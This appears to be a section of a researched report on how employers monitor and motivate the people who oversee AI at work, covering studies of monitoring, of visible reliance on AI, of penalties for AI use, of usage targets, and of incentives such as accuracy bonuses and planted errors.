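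Rotation can mean moving people between different tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Moving to a different task gives tired overseers a rest, but it maintains their skill only if the other task uses it, as when Alibaba's supervisors also handled their own customers. The Polish and Japanese doctors in effect alternated between working with and without AI, and their detection without AI fell in Poland but not in Japan. Neither study compared them with doctors who used AI all the time, so it is unknown whether alternating protected their skill.

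These remedies can only maintain a skill that a worker already has. New staff probably need to do much of the work by hand before they supervise an AI that does it, even though AI would often improve their output most. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, so a hospital that made them train without it would have missed some of those polyps.

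## Does being monitored make people work better, and does it matter whether a person or software does it?

An employer that asks staff to practise without AI, or to check the AI's output carefully, needs some record of their work to know whether they do. Collecting that record may also change how they work. Economists have argued both that monitoring increases effort and that it reduces it.

### Two predictions about effort

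Agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how to get someone with different interests to act on your behalf, predicts that monitoring raises effort. Suppose a worker who shirks saves effort worth g, and an employer who notices imposes a loss of L. If the employer notices with probability q, the expected loss is q·L. Many workers would also feel bad about doing a poor job, which adds a loss of m. They put in the effort when

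q·L + m ≥ g

Closer monitoring raises the chance of being caught slacking, so more people work if their own motivation stays the same. *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?* (Frey, 1993) argued that this motivation may fall instead, because workers take monitoring as a sign of distrust. Economists call this loss of motivation crowding out.

Suppose shirking saves a worker $10 of effort and getting caught costs $50. If the employer checks 10% of the time, the expected penalty is $5. A worker with $6 of goodwill toward the employer still works, because the penalty and goodwill add up to $11. If raising the rate to 16% offends the worker and reduces that goodwill to $1, the total falls to $9 and the worker starts shirking. At 25%, the expected penalty is $12.50, which is enough to make the worker work even without goodwill. In this example, 16% is the worst of the three rates because it reduces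 goodwill but is too low to deter shirking.

*Does monitoring decrease work effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2008) reports laboratory experiments in which most participants worked harder when monitored, but monitoring beyond a certain threshold crowded out some effort. Personal links between the participants who played employer and worker were important for this crowding out, which suggests that monitoring by software might offend people less than monitoring by a boss.

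In an influential experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2006), workers reduced their effort when an employer imposed a minimum requirement, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reviews later studies, which found that this loss of effort doesn't always cancel the benefit of control, and that it vanishes when workers consider the monitoring legitimate.

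Each of the two predictions can be right about some people. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely a company monitored its call-centre staff during their normal work. The staff were 768 telemarketing employees who phoned people to ask for donations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. A significant fraction shirked more when monitoring fell, but many others didn't change their behaviour. According to Innovation Growth Lab's database of trials, those who shirked more tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. Bad treatment may have destroyed their goodwill, but people who cheat may also look for reasons to blame their employer.

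Workers can also respond by moving effort to whatever the employer measures. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite studies by Belot and Schröder (2016) and Herz and Zihlmann (2024) in which performance got worse in the unmonitored parts of a job. This is a particular problem for people who oversee AI, because an employer can count the cases they clear far more easily than the errors they miss.

### What studies of electronic monitoring found

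Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, combined the results of 63 studies covering 70 separate samples.

| Outcome | Average correlation with monitoring | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing online | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

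These correlations are small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of −0.10 would mean that the average monitored worker was less satisfied than about 58% of unmonitored workers. The average correlation with performance is close to zero, but results differed between workplaces. The researchers' estimate of that variation implies that the true correlation would be stronger than 0.1, positive or negative, in about a third of settings.

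*Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024) also describes monitoring's overall effect on performance as neutral. According to Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) found no consistent gain either. An earlier version of that analysis found that workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively.

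Monitoring seems to be more strongly linked to lower job satisfaction when it comes with performance targets or feedback. Siegel and colleagues found that the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 with targets and −0.08 without them. For feedback, the correlation with satisfaction was −0.31 when workers received it and −0.10 when they didn't, and the correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and close to zero without it. This is surprising, because feedback is supposed to help people. It may have improved their output a little, since the correlation with performance was 0.05 with feedback and −0.02 without it, but this difference could be due to chance. An older meta-analysis by Carroll (2006) did find that monitoring used for feedback was associated with better performance.

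Much of this evidence can't separate cause from effect. Most of the field studies compared people who already had different amounts of monitoring, and employers may monitor more closely where work is poor or staff misbehave. That would hide any benefit to performance, and it could also explain why monitored workers misbehave slightly more. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem but may be too short for stress to build up. They found no correlation between monitoring and stress, while field studies found a correlation of 0.16. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about AI that interprets what workers write or say.

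### Writing for an AI judge

AI makes evaluation much cheaper. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, had three graduate students and ChatGPT grade the same 4,160 image captions. The students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total, or about $1.56 a caption. ChatGPT cost $11.67, or about 0.3 cents a caption, plus a day of a researcher's time.

In an online experiment in November 2024, 208 people each wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures. They knew that the judge would look for captions that were interesting, effortful and accurate. The researchers told a random half that the judge was ChatGPT and the rest that it was a person, and paid $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. ChatGPT and human judges later each graded every caption out of nine.

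| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from people | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT wrote captions that were longer by 0.278 standard deviations. They also pasted text almost twice as often, which the researchers take as a sign that they used outside tools such as ChatGPT. The pasting explains why they were faster but not why their captions were longer.

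It is less clear whether the captions written for ChatGPT were worse. ChatGPT gave them lower grades, but human graders scored them 0.10 points higher. These captions were 22 characters longer, and human graders gave about one extra point for every 100 characters, so length alone should have earned them about 0.22 points. Among captions of equal length, those written for ChatGPT scored 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation lower, depending on who or what graded them.

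That decline matters to an employer that wants short, polished text, but less to one that wants the captions people rate most highly, since the human graders slightly preferred the longer captions. Adjusting for length can also mislead, because the choice of judge itself affected length.

Almog and colleagues suggest that people value praise from a person more than praise from ChatGPT. Participants with a human judge rated how happy a high score would make them at 4.41 out of five, compared with 4.09 for those with ChatGPT. Everyone had a judge, so the experiment didn't test whether either kind was better than none.

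### When a person or an algorithm sets the minimum

The Vienna experiment by Dorner and Fellner-Röhling included people whom nobody controlled. It paired 244 participants playing workers, most of them students, with 244 playing employers. In each of five rounds, workers had 90 seconds to move up to 50 on-screen sliders to their midpoints. Both sides earned money for every slider placed correctly. In some rounds, the worker had to place at least 4, 13 or 26 sliders correctly or earn nothing.

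For some pairs, the employer decided in each round whether to impose the minimum. For the others, an algorithm decided, but its choice was actually a coin flip. Workers whose employer chose not to control them placed about 27 sliders on average, and the table shows how many more the other workers placed.

| Who decided | No minimum | Minimum imposed |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | 0 | +2.4 |
| The algorithm | +2.1 | +2.3 |

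Control by a person raised output by about 9%, while control by an algorithm made no clear difference. Controlled workers did equally well in both cases, but the effects differed because workers did least when an employer chose not to control them. Falk and Kosfeld's work would suggest the opposite, since an employer who waives control is showing trust.

The evidence for a difference between person and algorithm is weak. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and control had no detectable effect in the first round, which the researchers had planned to analyse first. The employers also chose when to impose the minimum, so those comparisons weren't random. The size of the minimum made no difference, so the results don't support the idea that stricter control does more damage.

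After the slider task, the researchers gave each worker 100 points. Workers could send any number of them to their employer. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the employer could return some or keep them all. Workers who had been controlled were more likely to send nothing, whether a person or an algorithm had imposed the control. Control may therefore reduce workers' trust in their employer even when it raises output, though only 23 workers sent nothing and control had no clear effect on the amount sent.

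Workers' ratings of their own motivation didn't match their output. They placed more sliders under control, but they rated their motivation at 3.4 out of five when an employer controlled them and 4.0 when an employer didn't. With the algorithm, they rated it at 3.8 whether or not they were controlled. An employer that relied on a survey would have concluded that its control was making people work less.

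### Fewer ideas under an AI monitor

People produced less under AI monitoring than under human monitoring in two experiments from *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024). Participants recruited through a university met in groups on a video call to think of themes for an amusement park. Either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. After three minutes, the monitor told every group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Participants then spent five minutes alone thinking of attractions for their park.

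In the first of these experiments, with 157 people, those monitored by AI had an average of 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by a person. Afterwards, 31% of the AI-monitored group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the other group. But the human assistant had met participants and spoken to them, while the AI sent a written message. The researchers removed these differences in the second experiment, with 117 people, and the gap narrowed to 6.2 ideas compared with 7.7.

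Participants in the second experiment also felt less autonomy under AI monitoring, scoring 3.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.6 for those with a human monitor. This helped explain why they criticised the monitoring more, but not why they had fewer ideas, since people who felt less autonomy didn't produce fewer. Those with a human monitor may have tried harder because they didn't want to disappoint the assistant watching them. The experiment had no unmonitored group, so it is impossible to tell whether the AI lowered output or the person raised it.

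The "AI" was only an account the researchers had set up, and its criticism was unrelated to how well a group was doing. One participant complained that it "wasn't that accurate". The experiments therefore show how people respond to an AI monitor that seems crude and unfair, and they might respond better to one that assessed their work accurately.

### Does it help if the purpose is development?

Schlund and Zitek then asked 814 people to imagine selling products by telephone at a company that analysed a sample of their calls. They varied whether a person or an algorithm analysed the calls, and whether the purpose was to evaluate participants or to give them feedback for their development. Participants rated their autonomy and their intention to quit on a scale from one to seven.

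| Purpose | Who analysed the calls | Autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Algorithm | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Evaluation | Person | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Development | Algorithm | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Development | Person | 3.03 | 4.55 |

People expected less autonomy when monitored by an algorithm than by a person, but only when the purpose was evaluation. Changing the algorithm's purpose to development raised their autonomy rating by 0.69 points, almost twice the gap between algorithm and person, but the rating was still below the middle of the scale.

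Two other studies of imagined workplaces fit this result. In a study of 354 German employees, Pomrehn and Wehner found that people reacted better to an algorithm that allocated training than to one that allocated work. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) describes a study of 886 people by Wolff, Niessen and colleagues. When managers could see the data, participants felt that monitoring invaded their privacy more, were more anxious about being evaluated and were less accepting of monitoring.

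There is much less evidence from real jobs. Siegel and colleagues found too few studies to test whether a developmental purpose protects satisfaction or reduces stress. Workers who got feedback from monitoring systems had poor satisfaction, which is a reason for caution because an employer could easily describe such a system as developmental. People imagining a job have to accept the stated purpose, but people at work may suspect that a manager will use the same records to decide their pay. Keeping the records away from that manager would probably reassure them more than describing the system differently.

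### Adding a human supervisor

*Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) tested whether adding a person makes AI monitoring more acceptable. A representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults read about a factory worker whose employer was introducing a safety system. Depending on the version, human supervisors, AI or both watched for faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue. Respondents rated the job before and after learning about the system.

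| Rating, compared with human supervisors alone | AI alone | AI and human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Social value | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Respect for dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Respect for privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| Effectiveness | No clear change | No clear change |

The figures are in standard deviations. Respondents thought AI would do the job as well as people but would respect workers less, and adding human supervisors hardly changed these views. The effects on satisfaction, meaningfulness and social value were small. Respondents also didn't think the worker deserved higher pay to make up for AI monitoring.

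This result is plausible, because a supervisor working alongside the AI doesn't reduce what the AI records and may just be one more observer. But the respondents were judging how someone else would feel, and only about half of them had a job. The experiment also didn't vary whether the supervisor could overrule the AI on a worker's behalf, which might matter more than whether a supervisor was present.

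*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) comes closer to testing that kind of oversight. It compares management by a person, by an algorithm, and by an algorithm under human oversight. The preliminary findings suggest that human oversight can improve the algorithm's decisions and workers' trust. This is compatible with Nikolova's result, since workers may value a person who corrects bad decisions about them without wanting another person to monitor them.

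### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments used different tasks and rewards, and some had no task at all.

| Experiment | Task | Did better work earn more? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almog and colleagues | Writing captions | Yes | Behaviour |
| Dorner and Fellner-Röhling | Placing sliders | Yes | Behaviour and opinions |
| Schlund and Zitek, amusement park | Thinking of ideas | No | Behaviour and opinions |
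| Schlund and Zitek, call centre | None, an imagined job | No | Opinions |
| Nikolova | None, an imagined job | No | Opinions |

When their pay depended on their work, people produced at least as much for software as for a person. They wrote longer captions for ChatGPT, and they placed as many sliders when an algorithm was in control as when an employer was. When nothing depended on their work, they came up with fewer ideas under AI monitoring than under human monitoring. One explanation is that people want to please or impress another person, and that this matters most when they have no other reason to try.

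The kind of task may also explain the results. People who try harder at a slider task will usually place more sliders, but people who feel tense may struggle to think of ideas however hard they try. Because the tasks and rewards changed together, these experiments can't show which explanation is right.

People's opinions about imagined jobs help predict whether they will accept a monitoring system, and perhaps whether they will apply for the job or stay in it. But such opinions predict output poorly, as the slider workers' ratings of their own motivation showed.

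No one in these experiments had to look for an AI's errors, so applying the results to oversight takes some guesswork. Careful checking is hard to see and rarely earns a bonus, which makes it more like thinking of ideas than placing sliders. If that comparison holds, replacing a respected supervisor with software could make overseers less careful even if they cleared just as many cases. An employer could test this by planting errors in the AI's output and randomly assigning overseers to a human monitor, a software monitor or no monitor. The employer would then count the errors each group caught and the correct outputs it rejected.

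## What happens when an evaluator can see how much a worker relies on AI?

Monitoring software can record how often workers take an AI's advice as well as how good their work is. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested what happens when an evaluator sees both. Workers took the AI's advice less often and got more answers wrong.

### The Upwork experiment

In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, for a half-hour job categorising images. Each worker saw 50 blurred pictures and chose one of 16 categories for each, such as bear, boat or clock. An AI then gave its own answer. If the two answers differed, the worker could keep their own or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers, correctly, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

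The job paid $10. About 30% of the workers would get a second job at double the pay, and a higher rating from a human resources specialist improved their chances. For a random third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many final answers were right. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had instructions to favour whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so they had good reason to take useful advice.

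| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches when the two answers differed | 64% | 56% |
| First answers that were right | 55.3% | No clear change |
| Final answers that were right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Over 50 images, workers whose reliance on AI was visible to an evaluator switched answers about two fewer times and gave between one and two fewer right answers. They also spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but the extra time didn't make those answers more accurate.

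Workers whose reliance on AI was visible also weren't more selective about which advice they took. Almog simulated random rejection by cancelling 14% of the switches in the accuracy-only group, which cut that group's average gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4. The workers whose reliance was visible gained nearly the same amount, 20.3 points, so the additional advice they turned down was about as good as the advice they accepted.

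Both groups under-relied on the AI, since anyone who took all its advice would have scored 85%. Making reliance visible to an evaluator increased this under-reliance. If the AI had been less accurate than the workers, the same reluctance might have raised their scores, so the experiment doesn't show that visible reliance always harms performance.

### What the workers were afraid of

After the task, workers chose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profile would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible also learned that the feedback would show whether they had used it more or less than average. In the accuracy-only group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% in the other groups, where effort was still the most popular choice.

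Almog concludes that workers feared heavy reliance on AI would look like a lack of confidence in their own judgement. The instructions included a reminder that heavy AI use might concern future employers, so the experiment may have created part of this fear. But workers couldn't have learned from the reminder which compliment would help.

Reassuring workers about their reputation made no difference. Half the workers whose reliance was visible learned that the specialist already knew about their good record on Upwork. Their switching rate was 4.6 points below the accuracy-only group's, compared with 4.0 points for the other half. Workers often said that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet them by using less AI.

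Their fear matched how they judged other people. Almog rehired some of the workers and had 93 of them score 20 others from 0 to 100. The scorers earned more if they favoured people who went on to be accurate. One extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about 1 point, while one extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Accepting three more recommendations therefore lowered a score slightly more than getting one more answer wrong.

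Of two workers with the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more answers right unaided. An evaluator might reasonably expect that person to do better next time, so favoring that worker isn't necessarily prejudice.

Almog's model shows how such a penalty changes a worker's best choice. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever

p < κ

where p is the worker's confidence in the first answer and κ is the AI's chance of being right. If the evaluator penalises reliance, the worker should switch only when

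p < κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for accepting one recommendation, measured in correct answers. With an AI that is 85% likely to be right and a penalty of 0.36, the worker should switch only when less than 49% sure. A worker who is 60% sure keeps an answer that is probably worse than the AI's.

But the workers gave up more accuracy than this penalty could justify. If the specialist scored people as the workers did, switching 4.3 points less often would have gained them about 1.5 points, but the lower accuracy would have lost them 2.7. They could have protected their image with less loss of accuracy by rejecting only the advice they doubted most.

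### Do colleagues think less of people who use AI?

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people. They found that people who use AI at work expect others to rate them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do rate them that way. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes one experiment in which 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other employees, regardless of the employee's age, gender or occupation.

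Clinicians similarly judged a doctor less skilled the more the doctor relied on AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians to rate a fictitious doctor treating a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale of clinical skill, the doctor scored 5.93 without AI, 4.99 when using AI to verify a decision and 3.79 when using it as the main tool for deciding. The clinicians still considered AI useful for making assessments more accurate. All were volunteers from a single hospital system, surveyed in August and September 2024.

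Across 13 studies with 4,956 participants, *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found that people paid less to workers who had used AI. This happened with real payments to gig workers as well as in imagined cases.

In most of these experiments, people judged strangers. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for a colleague with an established reputation.

Recruiters seem to reward the ability to use AI. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), listing AI skills raised an applicant's chance of an interview invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points. This is consistent with the other results because AI skills on a CV add to an applicant's other skills, while using AI on a particular piece of work makes it hard to tell how much of that work the person did.

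### Is the penalty fading?

The penalty is weakest among people who use AI themselves. In another experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. In a further experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task that clearly suited AI.

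The best evidence that the penalty fades comes from software development. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, found that reviewers of identical code rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped write it. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) repeated the test with professionals, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code. It found no penalty, and its results rule out one as large as the earlier study's. But it compares different groups of reviewers, and it disclosed AI use only in the short note that accompanies a code change.

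Widespread use of AI doesn't seem to be enough by itself to stop evaluators from penalizing workers who use it. In a spring 2026 survey for Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 94% of American office workers said they had used AI in the past month. The software company also ran an experiment in which 961 such workers judged the same email. Those who learned that its writer had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for a prominent project. People whose teams celebrated AI saw AI users as barely lazier than non-users, but Atlassian didn't assign people to those teams, and AI enthusiasts may have chosen to join them.

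Patients' attitudes also suggest that the penalty may not die out as younger people take over. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They considered doctors who said they used AI less warm and less competent, and younger participants reacted more strongly. The penalty therefore seems to fade where AI has become a normal part of the job, and may persist elsewhere.

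### Hidden use

People who expect a penalty have a reason to hide their use of AI. For *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analysed 1,250 short interviews about AI at work that an AI interviewer had conducted for Anthropic. They used a language model to classify what people concealed. When the subject was how much labour had gone into a piece of work, people created or allowed a misleading impression in 82.4% of cases and resisted doing so in 5.5%. One software developer had AI do all the work while appearing to lead the project.

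People took more care so they could stand behind what they signed, for instance by checking the AI's references. Cases where they did this outnumbered cases where they didn't by about 1.4 to one. This is mildly reassuring for oversight because it suggests that many people who hide how little time they spent still check the content. The figures don't measure deliberate deception, though, since the category includes people who simply let others assume they had done the work.

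A ban can lead workers to hide their AI use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom gained a great deal from AI. Of the eight whose employers prohibited it, five admitted using it secretly. Employers can't oversee use they don't know about. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), people who concealed their use also kept colleagues from learning what the tools could do.

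Nearly 80% of workers in Atlassian's survey said they were entirely open about their AI use with managers and peers. That figure may be too high, since Almog cites research in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey.

### Employers who count AI use

Many employers in 2026 had the opposite concern, that staff used AI too little. Some began counting tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill usage. Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese article that relays figures from Fortune and The Information, describes a leaderboard built by a Meta employee. It covered more than 85,000 staff and named the 250 heaviest users. The top user went through about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, worth over $1.4 million at list prices. The leaderboard closed two days after the press reported it.

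Such counts may affect people's jobs. Huxiu also reports that 26 employees sued Meta after it laid off almost 8,000 people in May. They allege that the company considered token use and AI activity when choosing whom to dismiss, and that it kept counting during sick or maternity leave.

According to Huxiu, Amazon employees found that they could climb an internal ranking by giving the AI pointless tasks, and the company shut the ranking down. WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing" Padding Their Ai Usage* (2026) reports that by the end of October Amazon was telling staff to stop padding their use. Hale's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (2026) describes employees who feel they must use AI even when it slows them down, and who exaggerate how much it helps.

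### What a target of 200 queries produced

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this activity was empty at a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month and fined employees who repeatedly fell short 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once.

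In July, headquarters lowered the target to 100 after complaints that 200 took too much time. Some branches told their staff at once, others later, and 15 kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who submitted exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who exceeded the target by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
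| Queries that were repeated or had nothing to do with work | 31% | 18% |

The researchers compared branches that had switched with those that hadn't, and estimate that the lower target cut use by about 29 queries per employee a month. About 26 of these were repeated or off-task. The fall in useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Monthly sales among sales staff rose by 7%.

The sales result comes from more than 500 employees in eight branches. The study can't show whether they sold more because they wasted less time or because they used the AI better. It also doesn't show that the company should have had no target, because the original target got many people to try the assistant. A lower target from the start might have got them to try it with less waste.

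A target for queries mainly produces empty use, because a worker can ask a question and ignore the answer. A target for accepted suggestions would be more dangerous, because the only way to meet it is to accept them. In Almog's model, a reward for reliance makes the penalty λ negative. If the employer rewards each acceptance a tenth as much as a correct answer, a worker gains by accepting advice that is 85% likely to be right even when 94% sure of a different answer. This over-reliance lowers accuracy, as a penalty does. Neither Almog nor Gong and colleagues tested such a target.

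### What should the record show, and to whom?

Logs of AI use help an employer find out why errors happen. But if workers expect someone to judge them by the logs, they may change how they use AI. An employer could limit this by recording only outcomes, combining many people's records or letting workers control their own.

| What the evaluator sees | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Tested in these studies? |
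|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker's accuracy and reliance on AI | Who makes errors, and whether they accept too much advice or too little | Workers reject good advice | Yes, on Upwork |
| Each worker's accuracy only | Who makes errors | Doesn't show why | Yes, on Upwork |
| Totals for a team or type of case | Where the AI tends to fail | Hides individual carelessness | No |
| Only what the worker chooses to share | Whatever the worker is willing to discuss | Workers may share only what flatters them | No |

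Recording only outcomes is the best-supported option, since the Upwork workers were more accurate when the specialist saw only their outcomes. But Almog knew the right answer for every image, whereas an insurance office would have to recheck a sample of settled claims to find out which decisions were wrong. Even then, a handler with ten errors might have approved ten bad AI proposals or overturned ten good ones, and would need opposite advice in each case.

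Combined records can reveal faults in the AI without identifying any individual worker. If handlers across an office start overriding 15% of proposals on storm claims instead of 5%, engineers have a reason to inspect the agent that checks the weather. Combining records doesn't fix a bad measure, however. Korn Ferry's *The 'Carrot' Approach to AI* (2025) describes a law firm that promised each employee $1,000 if the firm as a whole used Microsoft's Copilot a million times in a year. The bonus doesn't depend on anyone's personal count, but pointless queries still add to the firm's total.

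A record that the worker controls would let a handler privately review which accepted proposals turned out to be wrong. The Upwork experiment provides limited evidence of demand for such control. Because the university's ethics committee worried that disclosure could harm workers, Almog asked those whose reliance was visible whether they wanted it included in their public feedback. About 30% asked to leave it out. They were asked after the task, so their answers don't show whether having that choice from the start would have made them more willing to take good advice.

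Almog had promised to remove the information for everyone if even one worker objected, and did so. If each worker decided separately, those who relied little on AI would have the most reason to publish their records, and evaluators might assume that everyone else relied on it heavily. Workers would then feel the same pressure to reject good advice as if the records were public. Letting workers control their records can therefore protect them only if evaluators can't tell who has withheld one.

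## Which incentives, procedures and staffing make oversight work better?

Hiding workers' AI use from an evaluator may stop the workers from rejecting good advice, but it gives them no reason to look for bad advice. Employers can use pay to encourage them to look for it. Employers can also change the order of work, which cases workers review, how much time they have and what they may do about the errors they find.

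### Paying people to decide for themselves

Accepting an AI's suggestion takes no effort, while working out an answer does. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this difference alone can lead a rational worker to accept advice that is worse than their own judgement. In their model, the worker follows the AI whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the worker are right, λ is the effort of working alone, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 1 penny. A worker who would be right 80% of the time then accepts suggestions from an AI that is right only 64% of the time. A bonus for right answers that the worker reaches alone removes this bias if it equals λ / P_H, which is 1.25 pence in the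 example.

The researchers tested two such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. Participants saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, then accepted the suggestion or chose from 16 categories themselves. Maximum earnings were the same in all three groups.

| | 6p per right answer | 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | 3p, plus 6p if solved alone when the AI was unsure |
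|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers in five minutes (completed × accuracy) | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI but barely changed accuracy. The targeted bonus raised accuracy most on pictures where people usually beat the AI, from 49.9% to 57.3%. The paper reports these differences as statistically significant, but differences this small between groups of 60 would normally be within the range of chance. The analysis weighted participants differently, which may have made the results look more precise than they are.

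Participants offered the targeted bonus also found the task more mentally demanding and completed fewer pictures, so they gave about 5% fewer right answers in total. The bonus could still be worthwhile where a wrong decision is expensive, but not where an employer mainly needs volume.

Paying the bonus on every picture encouraged people to game it. They chose to solve a picture alone and then submitted the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some probably reached the same answer on their own, but others wrote that they had chosen this route for the money.

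Paying people for accuracy doesn't fully correct deference either. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know, although the advice was usually wrong. When they earned money for accuracy, they asked the AI less often and answered more accurately, but became only somewhat more willing to admit ignorance. In oversight, "I don't know" is often the right response when a reviewer can pass the case to someone better informed.

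### Bounties, audits and planted errors

An employer can pay workers a bounty for each AI error they find. Under the contracting paradox, the bounty has to grow as errors become rarer. It also gives workers a reason to raise doubtful alarms, unless the employer penalizes false ones. Workers also have a reason not to tell engineers how to prevent the errors that earn them bounties.

Random audits, in which someone rechecks a sample of finished work, help employers estimate how many errors get through, but they give workers little incentive to check outputs when the AI rarely errs. If the AI errs once in 1,000 outputs and the employer audits 5% of them, a worker who approves everything unread gets caught about once in 20,000 outputs. If the worker values the effort of checking one output at $1, the penalty for getting caught would have to exceed $20,000 to make checking worthwhile.

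Planted errors, the remedy that Yin and colleagues recommend, avoid this problem because the employer chooses how common they are. If a share ρ of outputs contains one and each correction earns a bonus b, a worker who is indifferent to risk increases effort until

ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is how much a little more effort raises the expected bonus by raising the chance q(e) of catching an error, and the right side is how much it raises the cost of effort, c(e). The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the equation.

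Suppose a check costs the worker $1 and always reveals an error, and the bonus is $60.

| AI's error rate | Expected bonus per check if only real errors pay | Expected bonus per check with planted errors in 2% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.00 | $1.20 |
| 1% | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| 0.1% | $0.06 | $1.20 |

The planted errors cost the employer $1.20 per output in bonuses. The employer also has to prepare them and remove any that the worker misses. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bonuses are worth paying only if an undetected error does more than $1,200 of damage.

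Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing its past mistakes. Altered outputs are easy to produce but may not resemble the AI's real errors. Past mistakes are realistic, but an employer needs to have collected enough of them. The researchers tested their scheme only in simulations, which assumed that workers would respond as the model predicts.

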